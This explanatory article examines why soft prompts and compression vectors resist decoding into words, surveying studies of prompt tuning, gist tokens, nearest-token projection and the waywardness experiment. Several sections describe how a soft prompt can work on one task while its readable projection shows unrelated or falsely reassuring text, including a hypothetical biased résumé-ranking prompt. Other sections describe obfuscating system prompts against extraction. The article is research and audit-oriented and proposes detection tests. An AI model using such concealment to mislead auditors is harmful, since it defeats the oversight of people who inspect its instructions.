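# Why soft prompts and learned compression tokens resist decoding into words

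## What are soft prompts, gist tokens and memory slots?

Soft prompts, gist tokens and memory slots are short sequences of numerical vectors that steer a language model without using words. A soft prompt encodes a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A gist token encodes a written instruction, and a set of memory slots encodes a longer passage of text. A few vectors can thus replace a long prompt or a separately trained copy of the model. But a person who opens the file sees only rows of decimals. Since 2021 researchers have tried to turn these decimals back into language, which has been harder than one might expect given how closely such vectors are related to ordinary words.

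### From words to vectors

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Before it can process text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, write this step as a multiplication. For a vocabulary of V tokens, a token is a list of V numbers, all zeros except for a single one, and multiplying that list by the V-by-d embedding matrix picks out the matching row of d numbers. A prompt of L tokens becomes a grid of L rows. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, report that the Llama models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that row length ranges from 2,048 numbers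 in a model with one billion parameters to 16,384 in one with 405 billion.

After the lookup, the layers above receive only a grid of real numbers, and they run the same arithmetic on it whether or not its rows came from the table. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can therefore skip the lookup and supply a row of their own, perhaps one halfway between the rows for "cat" and "dog", or one far from every word. A hosted service that accepts only typed text doesn't allow this. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) says that continuous prompts, another name for soft prompts, drop the requirement that the vectors in a prompt be the embeddings of real words.

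*Neologism* learning gives the inserted vector its own token. The trainer appends the learned vector to the embedding matrix as a new row, and a user can then type the token between ordinary words, though it has no dictionary definition. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this method to skills such as sorting a list.

### Three ways to make such vectors

Prompt tuning fits the vectors to one task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) place a block of new rows in front of the embedded input and run the whole grid through a model with frozen weights. They measure the error on labelled examples, trace it back through the network, and use gradient descent to adjust only the numbers in the new rows, in whichever direction lowers the error. For a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five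 rows contains 20,480 numbers. The rows can start as random values, the embeddings of common vocabulary tokens, or the embeddings of the task's answer labels.

Soft prompts don't have to sit in front of the input or start as the embeddings of words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a model that handles both images and text to specialised object detection, using ten annotated images per domain. It places one to three learned vectors between the image and the text query. These vectors start as copies of the embedding of a single space character, so training begins with the prompt's meaning unchanged.

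Prompt tuning learns its vectors from examples of correct answers. Nobody has to write an instruction, so there is no original wording to recover from the vectors. According to *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024), the training also has no explicit constraint that aligns the vectors with natural language.

The same method can fit vectors to a single text. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, train a soft prompt to replace a much longer written prompt. They sample the model's continuations of the full prompt, then adjust the vectors until the model's predictions after the vectors alone closely match its predictions after the prompt. The training objective measures only how well the predictions agree, and their most heavily compressed prompts kept the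 general sense and sentiment but lost the fine detail. Kuratov and colleagues instead train a vector so that the frozen model, starting from it, writes out a particular text token by token. Both methods need a new round of optimisation for each text, and nothing learned on one text carries over to a similar one, an objection that Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023) raise against the earlier method in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*.

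A context compressor is trained once on many texts and can then turn any new text into vectors in a single pass, without further training. Three designs are common in this literature.

**Gist tokens.** In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) add one special token to the vocabulary and insert one or more copies of it between an instruction ("Translate this to French") and its input ("The cat"). They then change the attention mask, which determines which earlier tokens each token can draw on, so that tokens after the gist can attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction. Whatever the model needs from the instruction therefore has to pass through the gist tokens. Training is otherwise ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond well to many kinds of requests. Models with a separate encoder and decoder need extra masking. The instruction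 and the gist must not attend to the input, or the compressed form would vary with it, and the decoder must not attend to the instruction.

AutoCompressors, introduced by Chevalier and colleagues, split a long document into segments and append special summary tokens to each one. The model's outputs at those positions are the summary vectors, which are placed before the next segment as a soft prompt. In the main set-up, 50 vectors stand for a segment of up to 2,048 tokens. AutoCompressors concatenate the summaries of all previous segments, so the soft prompt grows with the document, whereas an earlier design passed on only the latest summary. The training objective is next-token prediction over the whole document, so the summary vectors are trained only to help the model predict later text.

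The **in-context autoencoder (ICAE)**, introduced in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023), uses an encoder to compress a text into memory slots and a decoder to generate text from them. The encoder is a copy of the language model with a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to frozen weights that here amounts to about one per cent of the model's parameters. It takes in the text followed by memory tokens, 128 by default for texts of up to 512 tokens, and its outputs at those tokens are the memory slots. The decoder is the original language model, unchanged. Pretraining trains the encoder to produce slots from which the decoder can restore the original text, when prompted by a special marker, or continue it. A second phase trains the encoder on questions and requests about a passage, with the decoder still fixed.

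These training goals differ in whether they require the original wording to be preserved, which matters for legibility. ICAE's encoder learns to make slots from which the decoder can reproduce the passage. Gist training requires only a suitable answer to the instruction, and AutoCompressor training rewards any information that improves prediction, whether or not the exact words can be recovered.

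### Input vectors and cached states

Learned vectors can enter a model at two places, and the entry point determines which tools apply to them. Soft prompts in the strict sense enter at the input layer, where word embeddings would go. Other learned vectors enter through the key-value cache.

The cache comes from attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text. At every layer, each token yields a key vector and a value vector. The model compares a later token's query vector with the earlier keys and gives that token a blend of the values, weighted by how well the keys match. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so software stores them instead of recomputing them. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of memory compression, describes the cache as a key and a value for each past token, in every attention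 head (one of several parallel attention units) of every layer.

Prefix tuning writes directly into this store. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) freeze the model's weights and train the activations of a few made-up positions at every layer as free parameters. They argue that continuous input vectors are more expressive than a written prompt, which can only use the embeddings of real words, and that setting the activations at every layer is more expressive still. It also lets training adjust the upper layers' activations directly instead of through all the lower layers. Direct updates proved unstable, so Li and Liang generate the prefix from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discard after training.

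Running the model over any sequence of input vectors produces a cache, but when an optimiser sets the cache's values freely, there may be no input sequence that could produce them, let alone a sequence of words.

Gist tokens are easy to misclassify. A gist token has a row in the embedding matrix, but that row is the same for every copy of the token and every instruction. As Mu and colleagues point out, the activations above it vary with the instruction, and their method stores and reuses the keys and values among them.

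| Design | Source of the vectors | Point of entry | Weights of the model that uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Optimisation for one task | Input layer | Frozen |
| Prefix tuning | Optimisation for one task | Key-value cache | Frozen |
| Per-text vectors | Optimisation for one text | Input layer | Frozen |
| Gist tokens | One pass over an instruction | Key-value cache | Fine-tuned |
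| AutoCompressors | One pass over each segment | Input layer | Fine-tuned |
| ICAE memory slots | One pass over a text | Input layer | Frozen |

The most obvious way to put a vector into words is nearest-token projection. Khashabi and colleagues multiply the learned vector entry by entry with each row of the embedding matrix, add up the products, and choose the token with the highest total. Lester and colleagues instead use cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length. Suppose a toy vocabulary has "red" at (1, 0) and "blue" at (0, 1). The learned vector (0.9, 0.7) scores 0.9 against "red" and 0.7 against "blue", so it projects to "red". The vector (5, 4.9) also projects to "red".

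Nearest-token projection compares a vector with a table of word vectors, and only the input layer has such a table. At the seventeenth layer, for example, there is no single key for "cat", because above the bottom layer a token's key depends on the words before it. The method therefore applies directly to soft prompts, summary vectors and memory slots, but not to prefixes or the cached states of gist tokens. Even where it applies, it can fail badly. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that solve one task but whose nearest tokens form an unrelated text.

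### What a reading could achieve

People want to put these vectors into words so they can check what a system was told to do or what it has stored from an earlier document. Unlike a typed instruction, a soft prompt consists of numbers that a colleague can't simply read. Colaco and Lahjouji list this opacity as the trade-off for the higher compression that vectors allow.

A *reading* is any text that someone offers as the content of a learned vector, however they obtained it. For a soft prompt trained to sort news articles by topic, "Reply politely to the customer" would be a fluent but wrong reading, while "Sort the article into world, sports, business or technology" would name the right task. But the vectors may also have picked up habits from the training examples, such as filing stories about football clubs' finances under sports. A reading that accounts for everything the vectors make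 the model do would have to include those habits too.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) train a model to translate soft prompts into text and measure these standards separately. Fluency is their lowest priority. To check whether a translation names the right task, they measure its overlap with a written task description, both in shared word sequences and in meaning. They use the description as a stand-in because nobody knows how to obtain the true text of a soft prompt. They argue that a truthful account of the task should also truthfully describe what the vectors encode, "even if not in its entirety".

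When vectors are made from a text, a description of them is easier to grade because we can compare it with the original. But the original can contain more than the vectors do. If a set of memory slots has lost a date, a description that repeats the source passage exactly identifies the right text but includes a fact the model cannot get from the slots.

The check on the most demanding standard is the substitution test: take the learned vectors away, put their reading in their place as an ordinary written prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Kongsomjit and colleagues run it by giving the translated text to the model as a standalone prompt and comparing the outputs with the correct answers. The result needs a scale, with the score under the learned vectors at the top and the score with no prompt at all at the bottom. If a bare model gets 50 per cent of answers right, the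 soft prompt lifts it to 90 and the reading lifts it to 70, the reading has preserved half of the effect. (The figures are invented. Mu and colleagues use the same kind of scale for gist tokens, between a model that has the instruction and one that does not.)

However, two prompts can both score 80 per cent and fail on different questions. Wingate and colleagues' training objective suggests a stricter version of the test, which compares the model's predictions under the reading with its predictions under the vectors, including its mistakes. Any version of the test covers only the inputs tried.

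A good score also leaves open where the reading's content came from. The procedure in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows the model the training images along with the learned vectors, prompts it to describe the objects to detect, condenses the descriptions into one instruction, and scores the original model on that instruction without the vectors. Because a capable model could write a decent instruction from the images alone, the experimenters repeat the procedure without the vectors when generating the descriptions, and attribute only the difference in score to the vectors.

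A poor score also doesn't prove that a reading is false. Berthon and colleagues asked several open models to perform a logical operation on three-bit strings, with three worked examples each time. Adding the keyword "XOR" raised accuracy well above both the examples alone and the examples plus a correct description of the operation in plain English. If an accurate description can help a model less than a single familiar token, an accurate description of a learned vector can fall short too.

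## Does the nearest vocabulary word say what a soft prompt does?

Lester and colleagues tried nearest-token projection on their own soft prompts in 2021. Their ideal interpretable prompt was natural language that clearly describes the task, asks the model outright for a result, and lets a reader see why the model responded as it did. To check how close their prompts came, they listed the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each trained vector by cosine distance. The results looked promising when read word by word.

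The five nearest neighbours of a trained vector tended to be related words. One vector's neighbours were forms of a single word, such as "technology", "Technologies" and "technological", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters around them. Prompt tuning doesn't require trained vectors to lie near related words, and Lester and colleagues took the clusters as a sign that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

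The neighbours also included the tasks' answer labels. That means little when training starts from the labels' own embeddings, as it did by default, because a vector that barely moves keeps its original neighbour. But the labels also appeared when training started from random numbers or common words, and they tended to be near several vectors at once. This is the strongest finding in Lester and colleagues' analysis, because random starting values can't explain why the labels appeared. They suggest that the prompt stores the expected answers for reference.

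Words like "science", "technology" and "engineering" were often among the nearest neighbours of a soft prompt for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. About 20 per cent of the BoolQ questions fall into a nature and science category, so perhaps the prompt prepares the model for a certain subject area. But a person who saw only those words would probably guess that the prompt was for sorting science articles, and would have no reason to guess that it was for answering yes-or-no questions, most of them on other subjects.

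Lester and colleagues report that the neighbours made little sense when read as running text. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same neighbours. They attribute this either to spare room in the prompt or to the model's difficulty in tying information to a position. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how typical the tidy clusters were. They also don't report testing whether the nearest words work in place of the learned vectors.

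### The waywardness experiment

Khashabi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. Instead of reading words off a finished prompt, they chose the words in advance and tried to train a working prompt that projects to them. Their prompt waywardness hypothesis covers any prompt length L, any model and any dataset. For each such combination, they propose, there is a small number Δ such that for every text t of L tokens some soft prompt p meets two conditions:

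- the test loss of p differs by less than Δ from the test loss of p*, the best soft prompt of length L for the task;
- the nearest-token projection of p is exactly t.

In other words, a soft prompt can do almost as well as the best one while its nearest words spell out any text at all, including the definition of a contradictory task. The hypothesis claims only that such prompts exist. To find them, Khashabi and colleagues added a term to the ordinary prompt-tuning objective:

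total loss(p) = task loss(p) + γ × ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

Here E(t) is the grid of embeddings for the target text, and ‖p − E(t)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and the corresponding numbers in the prompt. Dividing by L gives the average per token. The weight γ (gamma) controls how strongly the formula penalizes distance from the target text. With γ at zero, the formula is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ keeps the prompt so close to the target text's embeddings that it is effectively a written prompt for the wrong task.

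In the toy vocabulary with "red" at (1, 0) and "blue" at (0, 1), let "red" be the target and γ be 0.01. A vector at (0.9, 0.7) has a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50 from "red", so its penalty is 0.005. At (0.6, 0.7), the squared distance is 0.65 and the penalty is 0.0065, but the vector now projects to "blue". Gradient descent can still end up there if the task loss is lower by more than 0.0015. Because the penalty discourages a change of nearest word but doesn't prevent it, the projections in the experiment sometimes miss the target by a word or two.

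The main runs used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and five classification datasets. The task in SST-2 and SST-5 is to rate film reviews, on a two-point scale in the first and a five-point scale in the second. In AGNews the task is to identify the topic of a news story, in Subj to decide whether a sentence is subjective, and in TREC to identify the type of answer a question requires.

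Khashabi and colleagues collected 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks, from a collection called Natural-Instructions, and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large corpus of text. They trained a prompt for every pairing of text and dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 930 runs of about six minutes each. For comparison, they trained unconstrained prompts of the same length, with γ set to zero. They measured each prompt's accuracy and the word overlap between its projection and the target text, expressed as an F1 percentage. An F1 of 94 per cent typically means that one word differs.

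The following averages are for γ = 0.01. "Relative loss" is the drop in accuracy as a share of the unconstrained accuracy. The last column comes from a separate run that used true task definitions as the target texts.

| Dataset | Classes | Unconstrained accuracy (%) | Accuracy with irrelevant target (%) | Relative loss (%) | Word overlap with target (%) | Relative loss with true definition (%) |
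|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 | 0.9 |
| AGNews | 4 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 | 1.4 |
| Subj | 2 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| TREC | 6 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 | 0.5 |

On four of the five datasets, the projection matched at least 94 per cent of an irrelevant text, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent or less. On TREC, the overlap was 86 per cent and the loss slightly larger. Khashabi and colleagues suspect that effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn in any case.

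One AGNews prompt projects, word for word, to an instruction to state "the conclusion you can reach by combining the given Fact 1 and Fact 2". It sorts news stories by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy, slightly above the average for unconstrained prompts. Another prompt projects to a line of C++ code that keeps a number between a minimum and a maximum. It rates film reviews on the five-step scale with 50.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as the unconstrained average.

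When a prompt's projection differs slightly from the target text, the words that differ sometimes seem related to the task. One SST-5 target sentence ends with "passive sheep". The prompt that reproduces it exactly scores 51.2 per cent, while one that projects to "terrible sheep" scores 53.6. In the C++ example, "terrible" replaces a comma and accuracy rises from 50.5 to 52.0. "Terrible" is one of the five answer labels that Kongsomjit and colleagues list for this dataset, and labels also appeared among the neighbours in Lester and colleagues' prompts. In the AGNews example, the words that differ are "Category" and "Messi", which also make some sense for sorting news by topic, but accuracy doesn't rise. These few published examples are suggestive at most.

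On every dataset, accuracy fell more when the target text was an instruction for another task than when it was a random sentence. The average drops were about 2.2 and 0.6 per cent. An instruction for the wrong task may still influence the model even when the vectors are slightly off its embeddings. This influence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that the nearest words have no effect.

### Does a true description help?

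If the nearest words carried a prompt's function, a prompt near an accurate description of its task should perform better than one near a line of C++. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five true definitions for each task and repeated the training with these as targets. The average relative loss was 1.6 per cent, against about 1.4 per cent for the irrelevant texts, so there is no sign that true definitions helped overall. They did better on SST-5 and TREC but worse on the other three datasets, with a loss of 4.1 per cent on Subj.

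This result may not hold for models trained to follow instructions. GPT-2 had no such training, so a correct task definition may do little for it even as an ordinary written prompt. A model that follows instructions might benefit from a soft prompt that starts near the correct definition. The published comparison can't settle this, because Khashabi and colleagues report the accuracy of the learned vectors but not of the target texts used as written prompts.

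Khashabi and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt and the size of the model. On AGNews they tried target texts of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens. The method failed with four tokens. When the prompt kept its accuracy, its projection matched less than 60 per cent of the target, probably because four vectors leave too little room both to perform the task and to match the text. From seven tokens upward the loss of accuracy was marginal, and from 14 upward the overlap was nearly perfect. The hypothesis therefore holds for every length only if Δ can be large for short prompts, which they allow by letting Δ depend on length, model and dataset.

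To test the effect of model size, they used SST-2 and the 30 random sentences, choosing γ so that the overlap stayed above 98 per cent. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, lost 1.2 per cent of its accuracy, the two middle sizes lost 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 0.2 per cent. Larger models therefore made it easier to hide one task behind another text, at least within this family and on this one dataset.

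### Built to mislead

The waywardness experiment started every prompt at the embeddings of its target text and used a penalty to keep it there, so the projection matched the text by design. The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to make, but not how often ordinary training, without a target text, produces them.

The unconstrained prompts in the comparison also started at the target text, which is slightly unusual. Khashabi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in accuracy between this start and the more common one from random frequent words. They remark, without giving figures, that ordinary training from different starting points leads to different prompts, and that these prompts project to seemingly irrelevant words.

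Later researchers have sometimes overstated the finding. In 2026, Kongsomjit and colleagues, who trained a translator whose descriptions keep 32 per cent of a soft prompt's performance, cited the experiment as having shown that nearest-token projections are "often misleading", but the experiment did not measure how often they mislead.

If the person who trained a soft prompt had a reason to choose its nearest words, those words are no evidence about the task, because the same person could have attached them to a prompt for any other task. Khashabi and colleagues also prove that infinitely many vectors project to each word, so the trainer always has many vectors to choose from. If nobody steered the projection, the nearest words might still hint at the task, as the labels did for Lester and colleagues. Finding out how much they reveal requires testing prompts from ordinary training.

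### Ordinary training on newer models

The largest model in the original experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. The trend across the four GPT-2 sizes suggests that larger models would be even more wayward, but four points on one dataset are weak evidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, with chosen target texts and a distance penalty, on a model from 2024 or later. Several recent studies do look at the nearest words of prompts trained without a target text.

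The nearest vocabulary word can be the same for soft prompts that make a model do different things. The clearest example is in an appendix to *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026). The experimenters used Qwen3-VL-2B, an Alibaba model with about two billion parameters, on text alone. They trained soft prompts of ten vectors each to make it add or multiply a short list of numbers that came without any instruction. There were four prompts, one for each operation with one-digit and two-digit numbers, and with them the model gave the exact answer in 86 to 100 per cent of the test cases. The nearest vocabulary token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol.

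The vectors were also close to their nearest words, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The words were still useless, so closeness alone is not a reason to trust a projection. The experimenters' explanation is that a lightly trained prompt of ten vectors just happens to sit in that part of the space.

Their main experiments, on object detection with the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, include the substitution test that the earlier studies lack. They replaced each trained vector with its nearest vocabulary token and ran the model again on nine datasets. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the model finds and labels the objects in an image. The model averaged 8.9 without any added prompt, 13.1 with the trained vectors, and 9.9 with the nearest tokens, so the tokens kept about a quarter of the improvement.

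The experimenters set aside one dataset on which every prompt scored zero. On six of the remaining eight, the nearest tokens beat the bare model and kept about a third of the gain. On the other two, they did worse than no prompt. In the main text, the experimenters describe this as retaining "most of the adaptation", but the appendix figures don't support that. The margins are also small compared with the noise. Retraining the same prompt from a different random seed changed the score by 28 per cent on average, and the experimenters advise treating differences below about one point as ties. By that rule, the nearest tokens clearly beat the bare model on four datasets.

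It seems a person would learn very little from these tokens. After training, the vectors' nearest words were still close to the space character the vectors had started from. When the experimenters asked the model to describe the vectors, it treated them as their closest token, usually the space. These blank readings don't mention aircraft or wood defects, regardless of how the vectors affect the score. Lester and colleagues' prompts kept their initial labels in a similar way. A nearest word may therefore reflect where training began, and a person who doesn't know the starting point can't distinguish this from something the prompt learned.

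In one case in the same study, the learned vectors' nearest neighbours did reveal their content. The experimenters removed the object's name from the text query, so that the vectors had to stand in for it. They compared the vectors with the model's representations of image patches, which are small squares cut from a picture, and the closest patches showed the missing object. The vectors therefore encoded recognisable content that the nearest words did not reveal. The match with the patches disappeared when the object's name was restored to the query.

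Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, come closest to testing ordinary prompts on a recent text model. They wanted decoding the soft prompt into words to fail, because their goal was to protect a company's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's replies, from people who trick the chatbot into revealing it. Starting from random values, they trained a soft prompt for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 until the model's answers matched those it gives under a written prompt such as "Reply with a pirate accent."

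The soft prompt copied the original prompt's behavior well. Pape and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, to compare answers with those from the original prompt on TruthfulQA, a set of trivia-style questions. Answers from the soft prompt scored 40, where higher is closer, and answers from an empty prompt scored 18. A second batch of answers from the original prompt scored 37, so the soft prompt matched the original answers as closely as rerunning the original prompt did.

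They then tried three ways of recovering the hidden instructions. The most successful one needed full access to the model and the learned vectors, and it yielded individual words but no meaningful text. For comparison, they searched for sequences of ordinary tokens that would have the same effect. One of these contained "Speak pirate tone" amid gibberish, which reveals the hidden instruction. So the same behaviour was partly readable when the prompt had to consist of real tokens, but almost unreadable when it could be any vectors. This study has no target text and no distance penalty, so the main objection to the waywardness experiment doesn't apply. However, its prompts were trained to imitate a written instruction, and prompts trained on labelled examples may end up elsewhere in the embedding space.

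Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the pessimistic view most bluntly in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*. They write that a soft prompt's nearest tokens are gibberish and that using those tokens as a written prompt loses all of the gain, though they give no figures for the second claim. Their soft prompts, trained for BoolQ on a very small T5 model, reached 62 per cent accuracy, against 38 per cent without a prompt. These figures add up to 100, as they would if the model always gave one answer without the prompt and always the other with it. If that happened, the prompt had learned little that any method of decoding could have recovered.

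In these studies, the nearest words sometimes include an answer label, a subject area or an isolated word from the original instruction. No prompt projected to a sentence stating its task unless someone had put that sentence there.

### A harmless label on a harmful prompt

Khashabi and colleagues worried most about the case where someone has deliberately made a soft prompt project to a chosen sentence. They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking résumés by qualifications and merit. By design or by accident, the prompt also marks down applicants from a minority group. To reassure customers, the company shows them the nearest-token projection, which is a fair-sounding definition of the ranking task. Customers may test the prompt on a few résumés, but they won't notice the bias if none of the résumés come from that group.

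The résumé prompt is hypothetical. In their experiments, Khashabi and colleagues hid harmless tasks behind irrelevant texts. The résumé prompt looks easier to build than theirs, because its cover text describes nearly the same task as the one the prompt performs.

A customer could try to catch this with three measures that Patel and colleagues propose for checking whether a projection is faithful. The simplest is the average squared distance between the learned vectors and their nearest vocabulary embeddings. It doesn't help here, because the waywardness objective penalizes almost exactly this quantity, so a seller who trains a prompt that way gets a small distance as well as reassuring text.

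Another measure is a substitution test, which replaces the soft prompt with its projected text and measures the gap in task performance. This would probably reveal the mismatch in the news-sorting prompt that projects to an instruction about combining facts, because it's hard to see how that instruction would help a model sort news. The test is much weaker against the résumé prompt. Its cover text is a sensible prompt for ranking résumés, so both versions would rank most applicants similarly, and the seller could attribute any remaining gap to the usual advantage of tuned prompts.

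Patel and colleagues' remaining measure is the average squared difference between the model's scores for every vocabulary token when it is given the vectors and when it is given the text. This is a stricter test of whether the text can replace the vectors, but it still covers only the inputs tested, and the customers in the scenario failed because of the résumés they didn't try.

Detection would therefore require résumés written for the purpose. A tester could prepare pairs that differ only in one detail signalling group membership, such as a name or a club, and run each pair with the learned vectors and again with the projected text. A difference in ranking that appears only with the vectors suggests that something in the prompt is missing from the text, while a difference that appears with both suggests that the model itself is responsible. The tester needs either access to the model and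 its input layer or the seller's cooperation, and has to guess which details matter. If the prompt penalises something nobody thought to vary, such as a gap between jobs or a particular school, the test won't detect it.

A customer could also reject the vectors and run the projected text as an ordinary prompt. The ranking may be somewhat less accurate, but this removes anything the seller hid in the vectors.

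## Why can a vector that maps to one word act like a different instruction?

A model computes with the exact numbers in a vector, but nearest-token projection keeps only the closest word. Two vectors can therefore share a nearest word and still have different effects. Khashabi and colleagues use two short geometric proofs to show how many vectors share a word. It is harder to establish why a model treats such vectors differently. Researchers have proposed several reasons but have tested only some of them.

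### The region around a word

Khashabi and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that infinitely many vectors project to each word under any projection that picks the closest word by a metric. A metric is a measure of distance that obeys a few rules. The relevant rule here is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

To prove it, take a word w and let D be the distance from its embedding to the nearest other word. Now take any vector v that is less than D/2 away from w. Every other word is at least D away from w, so by the triangle inequality it is more than D/2 away from v. That makes w the closest word to v. The vectors within D/2 of w form a ball, and even a tiny ball contains infinitely many points. (Khashabi and colleagues state this for "any metric", which is slightly too broad. If a metric puts all pairs of different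 points exactly 1 apart, the ball contains only the word itself. Ordinary straight-line distance, known as Euclidean distance, has no such problem.)

Suppose a toy vocabulary has four words in two dimensions: "good" at (1, 0), "bad" at (0, 1), "so" at (0, 0) and "the" at (0.4, 0.4). The nearest neighbour of "the" is "so", 0.57 away, while "good" and "bad" are both 0.72 away. Every vector within half the distance to "so", about 0.28, therefore maps to "the".

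The full region is larger than the ball that the proof guarantees. In this example, the vectors that map to "the" fill a triangle with corners at (0.5, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.5) and (1.7, 1.7), which has more than three times the area of the ball. In a prompt of several vectors, each one can vary within its own region without changing any word of the projected text.

In real models these regions can be very large. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors on six language models. Each prompt was meant to give a model the skills that another version of it had gained through reinforcement learning (training by reward). In every model, 84 to 100 per cent of the vectors still had their starting word as their nearest word after training. Yet in five of the six, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting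 word was only 0.25 to 0.34. This is an angle of 70 to 76 degrees, where 90 would mean no similarity in direction.

### What changes under the dot product

Khashabi and colleagues project a vector to the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with it, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The dot product isn't a metric, because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and a word's embedding may not even project to itself. The embedding of "the" scores 0.32 against itself but 0.4 against both "good" and "bad", so its projection is a tie between those two.

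No learned vector can make "the" score higher than all three other words. The embedding of "the" is a weighted average of theirs, with weights of 0.4 for "good", 0.4 for "bad" and 0.2 for "so". For any learned vector, the score of "the" is therefore the same weighted average of the other three scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest of them. "The" ties for the highest score only at (0, 0), where all four words score zero. According to Proposition 1, infinitely many vectors map to each word, but under the dot product no vector maps only to "the".

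In general, a word can score higher than every other word only if its embedding is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the embeddings. Each corner word has the highest score for infinitely many vectors, because doubling or halving a vector scales all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Many vectors therefore still map to the same corner word, but they fill a wedge that spreads out from the origin instead of an area around the word.

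The projection can't choose a word if other words' vectors enclose its own, but this is probably a small problem in practice. GPT-2 Large's vectors have 1,280 dimensions, and enclosing one generally takes at least 1,281 others. The prompts in the waywardness experiment also matched their target texts almost word for word, so the projection must be able to choose nearly all the words in those texts. The proof still has a gap, because Khashabi and colleagues set non-metric distances aside in a footnote as unnatural or degenerate, although their main text defines the projection by one.

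The cosine similarity that Lester and colleagues used gives a third set of regions. The table applies all three measures to the same toy vocabulary.

| Learned vector | Smallest Euclidean distance | Highest dot product | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | the | good | the |
| (3, 2) | good | good | the |
| (0.1, 0.05) | so | good | the |

The last vector reads as three different words, depending on the measure.

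Proposition 2 is meant to extend the result beyond nearest-neighbour projections by considering all possible rules that assign one word to each vector, whether or not the word is close. Khashabi and colleagues claim that a rule drawn uniformly at random from this set will, with probability 1, assign infinitely many vectors to every word.

Their proof uses a vocabulary of two words, so the set of vectors assigned to one word determines the whole rule. They need to show that this set has zero probability of being finite. They first take the probability that it contains at most one vector to be zero. They then argue that the collection of all two-vector sets has the same "size" as the collection of all one-vector sets, because the two can be matched one-to-one, and likewise for three vectors and so on. But a one-to-one matching shows only that two collections have equal cardinality, meaning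 equally many members, not that they are equally probable. For example, halving every number between 0 and 1 matches that range one-to-one with the range from 0 to 0.5, yet a number drawn uniformly from the full range has only a 50 per cent chance of landing in the lower half.

The proof also doesn't define what it means to draw uniformly from all such rules. One natural definition is to toss a fair coin for each vector. The conclusion then holds, because in any infinite list of vectors, the chance that only finitely many come up heads is zero. But a coin-toss rule assigns neighbouring vectors to the two words at random, and nobody would use it to read a prompt. Proposition 2 therefore adds little to the explanation of waywardness, even with its proof repaired.

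### Does depth amplify small differences?

Khashabi and colleagues ask why a model doesn't respond to every vector in the region that maps to "the" exactly as it responds to "the", which would make the size of that region irrelevant. They attribute the different responses to the network's depth. A soft prompt enters below the first layer, so a small difference between two prompts can grow at each layer. If each of twelve layers doubled a difference of 0.01, it would reach about 41 by the end.

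Real layers are less regular than this, and they can also shrink differences. The mathematical work that Khashabi and colleagues cite shows that deeper networks can represent more complicated functions of their inputs, but not that a trained language model does so around each word. In their own experiments, larger GPT-2 models lost less accuracy when their prompts had to project to an unrelated text. But the largest GPT-2 has longer vectors than the smallest (1,600 numbers instead of 768) as well as more layers (48 instead of 12). Longer vectors also give a prompt more directions to move in without changing its nearest word. The role of depth is conjecture until someone compares models that differ only in their number of layers.

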